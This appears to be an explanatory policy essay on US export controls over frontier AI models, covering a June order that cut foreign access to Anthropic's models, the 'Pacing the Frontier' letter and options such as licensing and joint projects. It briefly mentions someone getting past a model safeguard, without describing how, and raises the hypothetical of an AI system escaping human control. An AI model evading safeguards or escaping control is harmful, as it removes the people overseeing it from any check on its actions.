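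Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government has not published its own evidence. Kessler told the committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a telephone call. It is reasonable to worry that someone who could get past one safeguard might get past others, and Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards. Even so, a narrower order could have covered Mythos 5 and given Anthropic a few days to repair Fable 5. The new filter and faster reporting are improvements, but the government could probably have obtained them without cutting off every foreign user, because Anthropic was already working with it on testing.

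### What developers want

Developers have commercial reasons to support foreign access. They want the sales, and Anthropic had confidentially filed to list its shares a month before the order. They also want foreign governments to remain customers instead of paying for competitors. At the G7 lunch, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the leaders to resist the temptation to fragment. He, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued that all the countries present should have tools for cyber defence.

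Their enthusiasm does not extend to China, because they fear distillation. White House officials renewed the accusation of copying after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July. But when the administration considered acting against Chinese open-weight models, American technology companies objected strongly. The industry therefore has no single position on trade with China that a government could adopt.

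Safety can be a reason to deny foreigners access to a model or to grant it. Anthropic expected other companies to match Mythos Preview within a year, possibly without safeguards, so limiting access to a small group for too long would have wasted the defenders' head start.

A developer must also keep on reasonable terms with its own government, which can block its exports and cancel its contracts. Anthropic was in a weak position in June because of its dispute with the Defense Department over military uses of its models. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that Trump called the company "radical left" and "woke" at the time of the order. A foreign government might suspect that it had lost access because of a dispute inside the United States. That suspicion would be hard to disprove and would make any later American explanation based on security less convincing.

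### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Developers can also help a government offer restraint. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed. According to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the signatories warned that AI capabilities might soon advance faster than people could understand or control them. They urged the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning to moderate how fast AI systems take over the work of building their successors.

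These requests concern the speed of AI development and do not include handing models, chips or research to China or anyone else. The letter does not specify a method of pacing. A verified slowdown would still require each country to disclose something about its developers' work.

The endorsements matter to a bargain because companies that support a slowdown are less likely to fight a president who agrees to one. Anthropic said it wanted the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable mechanism as soon as possible. But endorsing a slowdown is fairly easy when nobody has written its terms, and each company may expect the eventual rules to hold back its rivals more than itself. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, arguing that China would not pause either.

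The Center for American Progress, a think tank, goes further than the letter's quoted requests and recommends limited sharing. It wants both countries to publish their latest research on keeping AI systems under human control, and thinks the United States might do so even if China did not, because a Chinese system that escaped control would endanger Americans too. This is a good argument for publishing, but it also means the research has little value as a bargaining chip, because the United States cannot convincingly threaten to withhold something it gains from giving away.

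### What a government can promise or deny

Export law mainly gives the government power to block sales. The government can also permit them, but permission brings access only if the company wants to sell. Permission was enough for Europe in June because Anthropic was eager to serve its customers there, but the leading American developers have chosen not to offer their models in China. Even if Washington promised Beijing access to Claude and lifted every control, Anthropic could still refuse.

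The June order also weakened promises to countries that the companies do want to serve. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls, which he had first imposed by private letter without asking other departments to agree. Allies could rely more on their access if a published rule stated when the government could suspend it and how much notice it had to give. The government's power to deny access is not completely secure either, because a court could decide that remote use of a model is not an export. The government would then need a new law before it could repeat what it did in June.

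A government could pay a developer to reserve computing power for a foreign partner, or to search the partner's software for flaws. Unlike export law, such a contract would give the developer a financial reason to deliver and could expose it to a claim for damages if it did not. But a developer can refuse the terms, as Anthropic did when the military wanted unconditional use of its models. A contract between a European buyer and an American company, of the kind Röttger proposed, would also offer little protection against a new export order, since the company would have to obey its own government. His trade threats are meant to deter Washington from issuing such an order.

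A licensing system, under which developers need official approval before they release a model, would let a government promise restraint by its companies. In most bargains over international control, that promise matters more than access, because the follower wants to know that the leader's companies will keep to the limits too. An executive order that Trump signed in June created a weaker process, in which developers may give the government a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. The process is voluntary on paper, though Kessler's remark about tools suggests what might happen to a company that declined.

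The Center for American Progress describes the result as a secret, de facto licensing system. It is almost useless in negotiations because Beijing cannot judge rules it has not seen. In a post before the September talks, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV demanded that the United States first prove its rules worked on its own companies, and asked for outside audits of developers such as Anthropic. This was partly propaganda, but it is a fair request from a follower. The system also exempts Chinese open-weight models, so American developers face tighter controls at home than their Chinese competitors. They could reasonably object to further limits unless an agreement also bound China.

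A joint project gives a government the strongest position. If the state owned part of a frontier model and held a copy of the weights, it could promise access without asking a company's permission. It could also promise to stop a training run and then do so. This would be very expensive, and the companies would resist losing control of their main asset. Public ownership also would not guarantee that the government kept its promises. The US government owned the whole atomic programme in 1946 and still ended the collaboration it had promised Britain.

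### Who should set the terms

Many people are uneasy that companies decide which countries can use such powerful systems. An opinion article in UN Today objects that Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview without a government mandate, international oversight or national accountability. Altman similarly told the G7 leaders not to cede their responsibilities to laboratories like his. Companies answer to their shareholders and cannot weigh access to a model against a concession on arms or trade. A developer that gives a foreign agency access for good technical reasons may also deprive its government of something it had hoped to trade.

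Critics usually reply that governments would do the job worse. The June order supports this view, since officials cut off close allies over a technique that apparently revealed nothing special about the model. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to all. UN Today also mentions the fear that state control could become a monopoly over a very powerful tool, which would be dangerous even if expert officials ran it.

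The claim that governments lack expertise is the weaker part of this reply. The Commerce Department has its own testing centre, which examined Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong. Britain's institute also tested them. The more serious problem is that nothing required Lutnick to wait for such findings or publish them. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

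Such a law could let developers judge which users can handle a model safely, while elected governments decide what to ask of other countries in return for access. The two decisions would still sometimes conflict. A president might want to promise a rival country access that the developer considers unsafe, and the developer could block the deal by refusing, unless the law also let the president compel it to supply the model.
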